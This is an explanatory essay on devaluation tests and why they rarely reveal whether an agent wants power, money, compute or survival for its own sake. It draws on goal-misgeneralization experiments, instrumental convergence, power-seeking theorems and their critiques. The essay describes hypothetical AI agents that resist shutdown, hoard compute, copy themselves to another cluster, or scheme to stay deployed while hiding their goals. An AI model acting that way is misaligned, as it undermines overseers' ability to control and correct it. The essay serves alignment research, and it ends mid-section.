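# Why devaluation tests rarely show whether an agent wants power, money, compute or survival for its own sake

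## What is a devaluation test, and what can it say about an agent's goals?

A devaluation test is an experiment to find out why an agent pursues a resource. An agent here means anything that acts to bring about results, such as a rat, a person, a game-playing program or a language model with tools. The tester makes the resource useless for the goal it seems to serve, then records whether the agent still pursues it. If the agent stops, the resource was a means to that goal. If the agent continues, it may want the resource for its own sake or have some other use for it.

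Psychologists developed the procedure on animals working for food. People who study AI systems have reason to borrow it because they want to know whether a system that gathers money, computing power or influence wants those things for their own sake or only for what it can get with them.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to get something else. A man might buy a ticket for the same bus every morning because he needs to get to work or because he collects bus tickets. While the bus runs, his purchases don't show which reason he has. If the company closes the route but keeps selling tickets, he will stop buying them if he only wanted to get to work, and continue if he collects them.

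This reasoning assumes that an agent drops a means once it stops working. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same assumption but limits it to well-functioning minds that are smart and knowledgeable enough to fit their means to their circumstances. A commuter who is half asleep or has not heard about the closure will buy one more ticket, even without wanting tickets for their own sake.

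### The test in rats

The animal version of the test has three steps. First, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings a food pellet. Next, away from the lever, experimenters make the pellet unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, researchers used the first method, giving rats unlimited access for an hour to more than 30 grams of the pellets they had earned with the lever. In the second method, a dose of lithium chloride makes the rat sick, and it comes to avoid the food it ate beforehand. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, where pressing now produces nothing.

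Experimenters withhold the food during the test so that subjects can't learn anything new from it. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (Friedel, Koch and colleagues, 2014) gives this reason, and describes a version of the procedure for people with tomato juice and chocolate milk as the rewards. If food arrived during the test, a rat that pressed the lever, got a pellet and found it revolting would press less the next time, whether or not it knew beforehand what the lever was for. Without food, the devaluation can affect the pressing only through what the rat already knows, which is that this lever gives that pellet and that the pellet is no longer worth having.

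Experimenters also have to rule out other explanations. A rat with a full stomach may press less for any food, so in the satiety experiment the same rats took the test twice, once full of the pellet they had worked for and once full of a different pellet that the lever had never given them. The mouse experiment in *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* uses ordinary grain for the same purpose. The devaluation may also have failed. To check for this in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, researchers gave rats ten minutes with both foods after the test and measured how much of each they ate. Friedel and colleagues excluded the data of two participants who refused to eat any more but did not rate the food as less pleasant than before.

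Devaluing a food sometimes reduces rats' pressing for it and sometimes doesn't. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers, each of which had earned a different food. After filling up on one food, they pressed its lever less than the other in a five-minute test in which neither lever gave food. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. In *Stimulus control of habits*, lithium chloride had put rats off sucrose pellets, and they ate far fewer than the control rats did. Yet in the test without food, they pressed as much as the controls and still picked the correct lever for each signal. Their pressing fell below that of the controls only when the pellets came back.

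Psychologists built the test to tell these two patterns apart. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the animal expects it to bring and how much the animal wants that now, and a habit if the situation triggers it directly, without reference to the outcome. Friedel and colleagues trace the method to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's research on animals.

### From habits to ends and means

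The rat experiments assume that a hungry rat wants food, and they test its lever pressing. That task has two links, the press and the pellet, and the experimenter devalues the pellet. Testing whether an agent wants a resource as an end or as a means requires a task with three links: an action, the resource it secures, and the end that the resource serves. The tester leaves the end as attractive as before but makes the resource useless for reaching it. For example, a key no longer opens a treasure chest, though the chest is still full of treasure. The end that the tester supposes the resource to serve is the *named goal*, and the test depends on naming it correctly.

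A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit. An agent that keeps gathering a resource after it stops serving the named goal is behaving as it would if the resource were a terminal goal, but the behavior could have other causes. Habit can also cause this persistence. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that an agent that acts on stored estimates of how good each action is needs a good deal of new experience before a change in an outcome's value reaches all of those estimates.

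The agent also has to find out that the connection is gone. A rat learns that pellets have lost their appeal by eating too many of them, but a program can learn that a key is useless only if it can observe evidence of this and draw the conclusion.

Two papers from 2022 contain experiments structured like devaluation tests, though they were designed to study *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Both papers used small neural networks that learned one game each. These networks are outdated now, but the experiments are still a good place to start because the resources in them are simple.

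### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, published 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues put an agent in a maze with keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by walking over it. If it reached a chest while holding a key, the chest opened and the key disappeared. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The reward came only from opening chests, so in the game keys were useful only as a means to open them.

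The researchers trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, and an agent that simply went after keys and bumped into chests along the way did well. The researchers then switched to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys in each maze had no chest to open.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game shows the keys that the agent is holding as small pictures in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures while a chest stood unopened. Trying to reach the pictures doesn't help the agent open chests, so the behavior looks more like an attraction to anything key-shaped than like overcautious stockpiling.

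An agent that cares only about chests can still benefit from gathering keys early, so doing this is not by itself evidence that it values keys for their own sake. The agent in these experiments discounts later rewards: a reward arriving after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. Langosco and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$. Suppose the agent holds one key, with one chest 5 steps ahead, another chest 8 steps ahead, and a second key one step behind. If it goes to the first chest before returning for the key, it opens the chests at steps 5 and 20, for a total of $0.999^5 + 0.999^{20} \approx 1.975$. If it fetches the key first, it opens them at steps 7 and 10, for a higher total of $0.999^7 + 0.999^{10} \approx 1.983$. Without the second chest, the second key has no use, and fetching it only delays the single reward, reducing its value from 0.995 to 0.993.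 An agent that cares only about chests should then leave the key where it is.

The informative keys are therefore the surplus ones, those beyond the number of chests the agent can reach. Even these can mislead, because the agent picks up every key in its path whether it wants it or not. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that goes out of its way for keys, and they show that it earned much less reward in the key-rich mazes than in training, but they don't report how often it made such detours. They also acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour.

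The researchers went further with CoinRun, a platform game in the same paper in which the coin always lay at the far right during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. To test whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall that had always stood beside the coin, they made the wall passable. The agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), includes the kind of baseline that would be useful for keys. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. Better dodging of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

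Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt keys-and-chests as a simpler grid maze, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. The true reward is 1 for each chest and nothing for a key. They also defined a second reward to represent wanting keys. It gives $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so a key is worth having even when there is nothing left to open. No agent was trained on this second reward, but agents with standard training scored high on it in the test levels while doing poorly at opening chests.

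The result held up in a new implementation, which also showed how hard the failure is to remove. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed some key-rich levels into the training, and the failure persisted until these made up around 10% of levels. In the original CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had been enough to improve the agent's behavior greatly. They then tried choosing the training levels by *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, which should favor key-rich levels as long as the agent wastes time on keys. This often helped, but in keys-and-chests it depended on knowing the best possible score. With exact scores from a solver, the most flexible method worked at every nonzero share of key-rich levels they tried. When that method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past play, it did worse than standard training, apparently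 because agents seldom reach a high score when chests are scarce.

### Shields with no monsters left

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if it runs into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield both vanish. Shields earn no points. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it cannot simply outrun them. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

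In this game the agent devalues the shields itself, because each shield it uses removes a monster, and any shields left after the last monster is gone are worthless. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and then ran all of them for 200 steps. A monster nearly always remains during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on 25-step episodes had hardly ever seen a board where shields were useless. During its training, preferring shields at all times worked about as well as preferring them only when monsters were present.

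On the long episodes, the agent with 25-step training kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agent with 200-step training. It did not ignore apples altogether, and Shah and colleagues place it in the middle of a range from wanting shields only when they help to always wanting them. The agent with 100-step training behaved almost exactly like the one with 200-step training.

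Unlike the keys experiment, this one included an agent that moved at random for comparison. Once the monsters were gone, the agents with longer training picked up shields at roughly the random agent's rate, as you would expect if they were indifferent to shields and sometimes stepped on one by accident. The numbers come from eight training runs for each episode length (out of ten, with the best and worst dropped), with 100 test episodes for each run.

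The 25-step agent sees the whole board and the number of shields it holds, so missing information is a poor explanation for its behavior. But its training gave it very little chance to learn what follows from an empty board.

These experiments show less about what the agents want than the word "goal" suggests. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a task well, and they state that their definition requires no inner representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues likewise write about the objective that an agent *appears* to optimize. In this sense, an agent can have the goal of collecting shields even if nothing in its network would count as wanting them. The experiments also don't show how common such agents are. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately constructed many of their examples to bring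 out the failure.

The two games do leave only a few explanations for why an agent keeps collecting. Keys only open chests and shields only stop monsters, so both are *single-use resources*, meaning that each serves one end. If the agent keeps collecting a resource when that end is out of reach, a tester can rule out that it is saving up for something else, because the rules of the game provide no other use. The remaining explanations are that the agent has a goal of collecting the resource, is acting out of habit, or has failed to grasp that the situation has changed.

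### Replace the key with money

In another version of the maze, the chests take coins instead of keys, and coins also buy shields, a map and extra time at a shop. The tester again removes all the chests, and the agent keeps collecting coins.

On the screen this looks just like the behaviour of the agent with too many keys, but the tester can conclude much less from it. The agent may have come to want coins for their own sake, or it may just as well want them only to get a map, time or protection. Closing the shop would help if the tester could be sure that the shop was the only other place to spend a coin and that the agent did not expect it to reopen. In a small game the tester can check the first condition by reading the rules, but outside the game nobody has a complete list of what money buys.

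Money, power, compute and continued operation are *convergently useful resources*, meaning that each helps with a wide range of different ends. When the company closed his route, the man at the bus stop quit buying tickets, which was enough to show that he wasn't a collector. He kept drawing his salary, but that doesn't show whether he wanted money for its own sake, because he would have done the same whether he was a miser or had rent to pay.

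## Why does removing one use leave the resource worth having?

If a man's bus route closes, he has one less thing to spend money on, but he can still spend it on everything else. Similarly, tests that devalue a convergently useful resource usually achieve only a *partial devaluation*, which makes the resource useless for one end but leaves its other uses in place. A *full devaluation* would make it useless for every end the agent could have. How much this difference matters depends on how widely useful money, compute, power and survival are, which researchers have debated for almost two decades.

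### The instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will rate being switched off as a very bad outcome and try to prevent it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro explained that the robot will also want space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost all goals.

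The argument rests only on the robot having a goal and some knowledge of what the goal requires, not on a fear of death or a love of energy. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection to one if-then statement about chess and being turned off, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it and explain it to his friends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, gave the general idea its name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. According to the thesis, some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. ("Final goal" is his term for a terminal goal.)

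People usually cite the instrumental convergence thesis as a warning about what AI systems might do. It also explains why a tester finds it harder to interpret an agent collecting coins than one collecting keys, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to collect coins.

### Power as average success

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it by averaging over goals.

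In their model, an agent moves through a finite set of states, and a reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the agent collects from state $s$ onward if it makes the best possible choices, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ as in the example of the keys. The power of a state is then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

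where $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state that the agent already occupies, which it can't change. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can take one of two paths. One leads to a dead end, such as being shut down, where it will stay forever. The other leads to a state where it can either stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the dead end, the agent gets that one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. On the other path, it can choose the higher of two states' rewards, which is 2/3 on average. The formula gives the same figures for the power of the dead end and of the other state, whatever the discount.

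With $n$ places to choose from, the best one is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. If a tester correctly identifies the agent's favorite and closes it, the average value of the best remaining place is lower. With two places, it falls from 2/3 to 1/3, the average for the lower of two random numbers. With ten, it falls only from 0.91 to 0.82, because the second best of ten is usually nearly as good as the best.

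The theorem compares two actions, going left and going right. It assumes that whatever the agent could do after going left, it could also do after going right if you relabeled the states, and that the agent can't reach either region any other way. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right the better choice. Different reward functions that favor left produce different ones that favor right. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favor right as favor left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions.

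"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a related result about shutdown for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could settle in many other states instead, most ways of shuffling the rewards among states put the highest reward in one of those. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

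These proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture from them that optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources. The proofs also assume that an agent sees the whole situation and always chooses optimally, which trained agents rarely do. Turner extended the theory to learned behavior in a later chapter of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

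An optimal agent doesn't always take the route that gives it more power. In an example from the paper, the first road keeps three destinations within reach, while the second leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is better for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the best of the three destinations is usually one of the two on the shorter road. So an agent may have good reason to pass up something that would increase its power if getting it means a detour.

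### What the resource is worth after one use is gone

Acquiring a resource is worth what it contributes to all of the agent's ends, minus what it costs to get:

$$\text{net worth} = \sum_i w_i\, g_i - c$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the agent gives to end $i$, $g_i$ is how much the resource advances that end, and $c$ is what the agent gives up to get the resource. The agent should pursue the resource when the result is above zero.

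The following numbers are only illustrative. An agent has six ends. The named goal has a weight of 0.7, and the resource advances it by 10. The other five ends have a weight of 0.06 each, and the resource advances each of them by 8. Getting the resource costs 1. Before the test, the net worth is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 5 \times (0.06 \times 8) - 1 = 7 + 2.4 - 1 = 8.4$$

The tester then makes the resource useless for the named goal, which removes the 7 and leaves a net worth of $2.4 - 1 = 1.4$. The resource has lost about three-quarters of its usefulness, but the agent still gains by fetching it and therefore keeps pursuing it. A key with no other use starts with a net worth of $7 - 1 = 6$ and falls to $-1$, so the agent stops pursuing it.

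The 2.4 is the resource's *remaining usefulness*, which is its worth to the agent as a means once it no longer serves the named goal. Suppose a second agent has none of the five minor ends but wants to hold the resource for its own sake, and holding it is worth 2.4 to this agent. After the devaluation, the resource's net worth to this agent is also 1.4. Both agents will give up as much as 2.4 to get the resource and no more, so measuring how hard they try won't tell them apart. How likely it is that an agent has the terminal goal then depends on what the tester knew about the agent beforehand.

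Raising the cost helps somewhat. If the resource costs 3 instead of 1, its net worth to the first agent is 6.4 before the devaluation and $-0.6$ after it, so the agent stops seeking it. Any cost between 2.4 and 9.4 has the same effect, but a tester who doesn't know the agent's ends doesn't know this range. A high cost also hides a weak terminal goal, since the second agent stops at a cost of 3 as well.

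The tester doesn't have to close off every use either. Each of the five minor ends contributes 0.48, so if the tester closes three, the remaining two contribute 0.96. That is just less than the original cost of 1, and the agent stops. The agent continues if the tester closes only two, because the remaining three contribute 1.44.

Adding up the uses makes sense for something an agent can reuse, like a computer, but a single coin can go toward only one purchase. If the named goal is gone, the best remaining purchase is worth 0.48, so an agent should leave the coin if getting it takes effort worth 1. If the same effort brings a purse with enough coins for all five remaining purchases, the total is 2.4 again.

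### Other ends, later tasks and doubt

The resource can still be useful because it serves other ends the agent has now, because it would help with tasks the agent expects later, or because the agent doubts that the devaluation is real or will last.

The five minor terms in the example are the agent's other present ends, which the tester may not know about. Suppose an agent is training a small program, and the tester arranges things so that extra compute no longer improves the result. The agent may still want the compute to check its work or to finish sooner, and perhaps nobody has thought of those as separate goals.

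An agent that has no other use for the resource today may still want it for later tasks. If it expects more work but doesn't know what kind, it has reason to keep resources that help with most kinds. Discounting reduces the value of later uses only slowly. At the discount factor Langosco and colleagues used, 0.999 per step, a use 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. In a small game, the tester can rule out later tasks by making clear that the game is about to end and that nothing carries over, but an agent with a continuing job has good reason to expect another assignment.

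An agent that doubts the devaluation may still want the resource for the use that the tester meant to remove. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ that the devaluation is false or temporary, the named goal still contributes $7p$ to the sum. Even the key, which has only one use, can then be worth fetching. If fetching it subtracts 1 from the sum, this happens when $p$ is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. If fetching it subtracts only 0.1, a probability of about 1.5% is enough. Testing with a single-use resource is therefore not sufficient, because the agent also has to believe that the chests are gone for good.

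The four resources differ in how easily a tester could deal with each of these.

| Resource | Other present ends | Later tasks | Doubt about the devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buys whatever is for sale | Keeps well, if the agent keeps its balance from one task to the next | A closed shop may reopen, or another shop may take the same coins |
| Compute | Makes many kinds of work faster or better | Unused processor time is gone, but lasting access carries over | The agent can often check by running something |
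| Power | Helps wherever the outcome depends on other people or on permissions | Lasts as long as the position does | The agent may be able to reverse the devaluation itself |
| Survival | Necessary for anything that the agent has to do itself | Necessary for every later task | The agent can benefit from a reversal only if it is still running |

Compute looks the easiest of the four to devalue. A tester can offer processor time that expires at the end of the task, which removes most of its later use, and can let the agent run a trial and see that the extra time makes no difference. Power is harder to devalue convincingly. A tester can tell an agent that its administrator account no longer helps with a task, but the agent may be able to use the account to change the rules so that it helps again.

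Survival seems the hardest resource to make useless, since any agent that expects to accomplish something by its own actions has a use for it. But if the chess robot wants only chess, and is certain that nobody will ever play chess again, staying switched on is of no use to it. This robot has only one use for survival, even though survival is useful to many agents with different goals. The test is hard to interpret because the tester doesn't know whether the agent has one use for the resource or several.

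### Does power really help with almost any goal?

The arithmetic depends on the agent having other ends that the resource helps with. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examined the general form of this assumption. Unlike Turner's model, his doesn't require agents to maximize a discounted sum of rewards. Agents choose among *lotteries*, each of which gives a probability for every possible final outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney gives it randomly generated preferences that don't favor any outcome in advance.

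The thesis is strongest for a resource that lets the agent improve slightly on any lottery it could get without the resource, whichever outcomes it prefers. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose to have the resource, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute come close to this, though he admits that the claim takes quite a bit of idealization. He argues similarly that survival takes no possibilities away, because an agent that is still running could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

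If every possible agent would make the same choice, a tester learns nothing about what an agent wants by watching it make that choice.

Most real choices close some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses an example, shown here with four outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

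An agent that is happy with any outcome except one should rule that one out, because it's then certain to get something it likes. The boost would give it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about a single outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Which option is more useful depends on the agent's preferences, so we can't settle the question by appealing to power in general. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but might be of limited use for predicting what agents will do.

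This limitation makes a tester's job easier, because when agents with different goals choose differently, their choices are evidence about their goals. If a resource forced the trade-off above, a tester could tell easily pleased agents from single-minded ones. The tester still wouldn't know whether either kind wanted the resource for its own sake, but would have a better idea of which other uses to look for.

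Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Such power would help with nearly any goal, so most agents would find it tempting unless they expected to do well without it or had too much to lose by trying. It is therefore hardest to tell why an agent still seeks power after a test removes one use for it when the agent is highly capable, and those are the agents whose goals people have the most reason to worry about.

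In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow defends a narrower version of convergence. Using decision theory, he finds that agents with randomly selected desires lean toward preserving those desires and toward choices that leave less to chance, but he doesn't find a general tendency to seek power. If he is right, a tester has less reason to assume that an unknown agent has some other use for power, so its continued pursuit of power after one use is removed is somewhat more informative.

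### Useful for a goal, but not always pursued

When Bostrom states the thesis, he goes from claiming that certain things would help with many goals to claiming that many agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to this step. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

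In the arithmetic, a scruple like this adds to the drawbacks of getting the resource. If getting it means doing something the agent minds by an amount of 2, the total drawback rises from 1 to 3, which is more than the resource's remaining usefulness of 2.4. An agent that continues anyway must have a stronger reason than the five minor ends. The tester needs to know that the agent has the scruple, because an agent that doesn't mind robbing banks will continue for ordinary reasons.

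Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Being useful for one goal doesn't make self-preservation useful for the whole set. That depends on what the goals are and how much weight each has.

The sum allows for this because a gain can be negative. Suppose the resource sets back two of the five minor ends by 8 each instead of advancing them. The other three contribute 1.44 and these two subtract 0.96, leaving a total of 0.48, which is less than the cost of 1. Before the devaluation, the net worth is $7 + 0.48 - 1 = 6.48$, so the agent pursues the resource. Afterward it is $-0.52$, so the agent stops. The test gives the same result as it would with the key, even though the resource still has three uses.

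Turner's theorem is about "most reward functions", but Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most shuffles of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but that doesn't mean the agent could easily have turned out to avoid it. Thorstad compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. The two values can be swapped on paper, but he didn't come close to having the opposite preference, and adding more crimes to his list of options wouldn't bring him any closer.

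He also argues that the count depends on how someone defines the states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If we accept this, designers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do about shutdown.

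Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power only if we have no other information, and that in practice we have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, replies that what matters is what will happen given designers' actual choices, and that anyone who thinks designers will choose badly needs to argue for that.

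Because of this objection, a tester can't use the theorem to work out how likely a particular agent is to have another use for compute or a reason to avoid shutdown. The tester has to estimate that from the agent's training and its behavior in other situations. If the estimate is low, the agent's continued pursuit of compute or survival is harder to explain as a means to something else.

Even if all of these objections succeed, the testing problem remains, because the objections target a much stronger claim. Thorstad denies that anyone has shown that AI agents are likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A resource's remaining uses can spoil a devaluation test without driving an agent that far. They only have to be worth more to the agent than the effort of getting the resource, which in an experiment may be a few extra steps.

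## How could a trained agent come to want a means for its own sake, and when would it show?

When an agent keeps gathering money or compute, we can almost always explain this by saying that the resource is still useful to it. The other explanation, that the agent wants the resource for its own sake, is worth testing only if training could plausibly produce such an agent. Evolution seems to have done something similar in animals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) mention in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that biologists often explain hardwired desires for food and play this way: both help with survival and reproduction only indirectly, but animals want them anyway.

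### Rewarding the act, whatever the reason

The theorem by Turner and colleagues is about power as a means. Alex Turner has since argued that training could also produce agents that seek power for its own sake. People will want AI agents that complete tasks reliably without supervision, and training will strengthen whatever behavior completes tasks. Many tasks go better with more money, access or compute, so training will repeatedly reward agents for gaining power.

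The reward strengthens whatever computation inside the network led to the act. That computation might amount to "get more compute when the job needs it" or simply to "get more compute". Both produce the same act during training, so the reward doesn't favor the one people want. Turner compares this to chatbots that flatter their users. Training rewards answers people approve of, and agreeing with people often earns approval, so the chatbot may learn to agree whether or not that helps the user.

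In the mild version of Turner's imagined case, an agent reserves slightly more compute than its experiments need, "just in case". In the stronger version, it pays to run a copy of itself on another cluster and writes in its reasoning that this will serve the user better. Turner admits that the mild agent's decisions could pass for innocent mistakes.

The main objection is that this is just instrumental convergence. An agent that does all kinds of tasks for all kinds of people has good reason to keep savings and spare compute, much as people buy insurance, even when it can't predict what it will need them for. Deliberation also has to stop somewhere. A muscle contracts on a signal without representing the purpose of the movement, but the movement is still a means. Similarly, part of a network could push toward more compute without representing what it is for, while the agent as a whole uses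 compute as a means.

Turner answers that he means the whole agent, which would seek power without any larger plan that calls for it. But the objection does succeed against his two predictions, which are that agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar situations in ways that don't seem to fit a larger plan. Both would also be true of an agent that follows prudent rules of thumb. Fully devaluing compute should still distinguish that agent from one that wants compute for its own sake.

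The maze agent that collected surplus keys is a small precedent for Turner's view, though habit might explain its behavior too.

### Motives that keep a system in use

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that developers retrain or discard AI systems that behave badly and deploy those that behave well. This favors any motive that leads a system to do whatever keeps it in use. One such motive is wanting to be deployed for its own sake. The essay calls an agent with this motive a *deployment influence seeker*.

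A *schemer* behaves the same way for a different reason. It has a further goal that it can pursue only if the developer keeps it running. It therefore needs an extra piece of reasoning, which is that it should try to stay in use only while this serves the further goal. During training, staying in use always serves that goal, so the condition never affects what the schemer does. Redwood Research suggests that training might cause such unused reasoning to weaken or disappear. The agent would then still try to stay in use, but as an end in itself rather than as a means to its original goal.

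Redwood Research thinks it far from certain that such agents will arise. Selection works only on behavior, so it can't separate motives that lead to equally successful behavior. A patchwork of narrower drives could do as well as either a schemer or a deployment influence seeker. Good motives could do almost as well, especially if developers use *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a system during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring, so that doing so isn't disobedient. Which motives emerge then depends on other tendencies of training, such as a bias toward simple goals. Redwood Research also expects real systems to have mixed motives.

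Redwood Research describes an experiment that could distinguish some of these agents. Developers honestly offer a system full control over its own reward inside a sealed environment. If it sets the reward to maximum, they will probably decide not to deploy it. An agent that wants only immediate reward should accept, while a deployment influence seeker should refuse and keep hiding what it wants. But a schemer should refuse as well, so the offer can show that a system wants to stay in use, but not whether it wants this as an end or as a means. The system also has to believe the offer, just as an agent in a devaluation test has to believe the devaluation.

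Neither Turner's argument nor Redwood Research's is based on an experiment that found an agent with such a terminal goal. The arguments make the possibility credible enough to test for, but they aren't a good basis for estimating how common such goals are.

### A bonus that never changes a choice

Suppose training produced an agent that values coins for their own sake. Whether a tester could notice depends on the form this takes, and a theorem about training rewards shows that nobody could notice one such form.

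An agent that gets a reward only at the very end of a task learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. These can backfire. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 point with every move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move toward the goal also earns 3 points, a move forward gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each round trip. This happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, where researchers rewarded an agent for driving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point.

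The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and add this bonus whenever the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in the agent's total reward. For any potentials and any environment, adding the bonus doesn't change the set of best strategies.

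To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the task never ends, the last state's term shrinks to zero. The bonus then adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every strategy's total. This depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't change which strategy is best.

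For a coin, let the potential be 10 while the agent holds it and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Picking up the coin earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. Each further step with the coin costs 1, because $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$, and losing the coin costs 10. If the agent picks up the coin, keeps it for two more steps and then loses it, its discounted total is

$$9 - 0.9 \times 1 - 0.81 \times 1 - 0.729 \times 10 = 0$$

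If it keeps the coin forever, the charges of 1 per step add up to 9 after discounting, and the total is again zero.

The theorem holds both before and after a devaluation test changes what the coin can do, so an optimal planner with this bonus will act the same as one without it. Both will leave a coin that has lost every use and takes some effort to get, and both will fetch one that still has enough other uses. No test based only on choices, including a devaluation test, can detect a bonus of this form in an optimal planner. Such an agent arguably doesn't want coins for their own sake at all, since it would never give up anything for a useless one.

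### When the bonus does show

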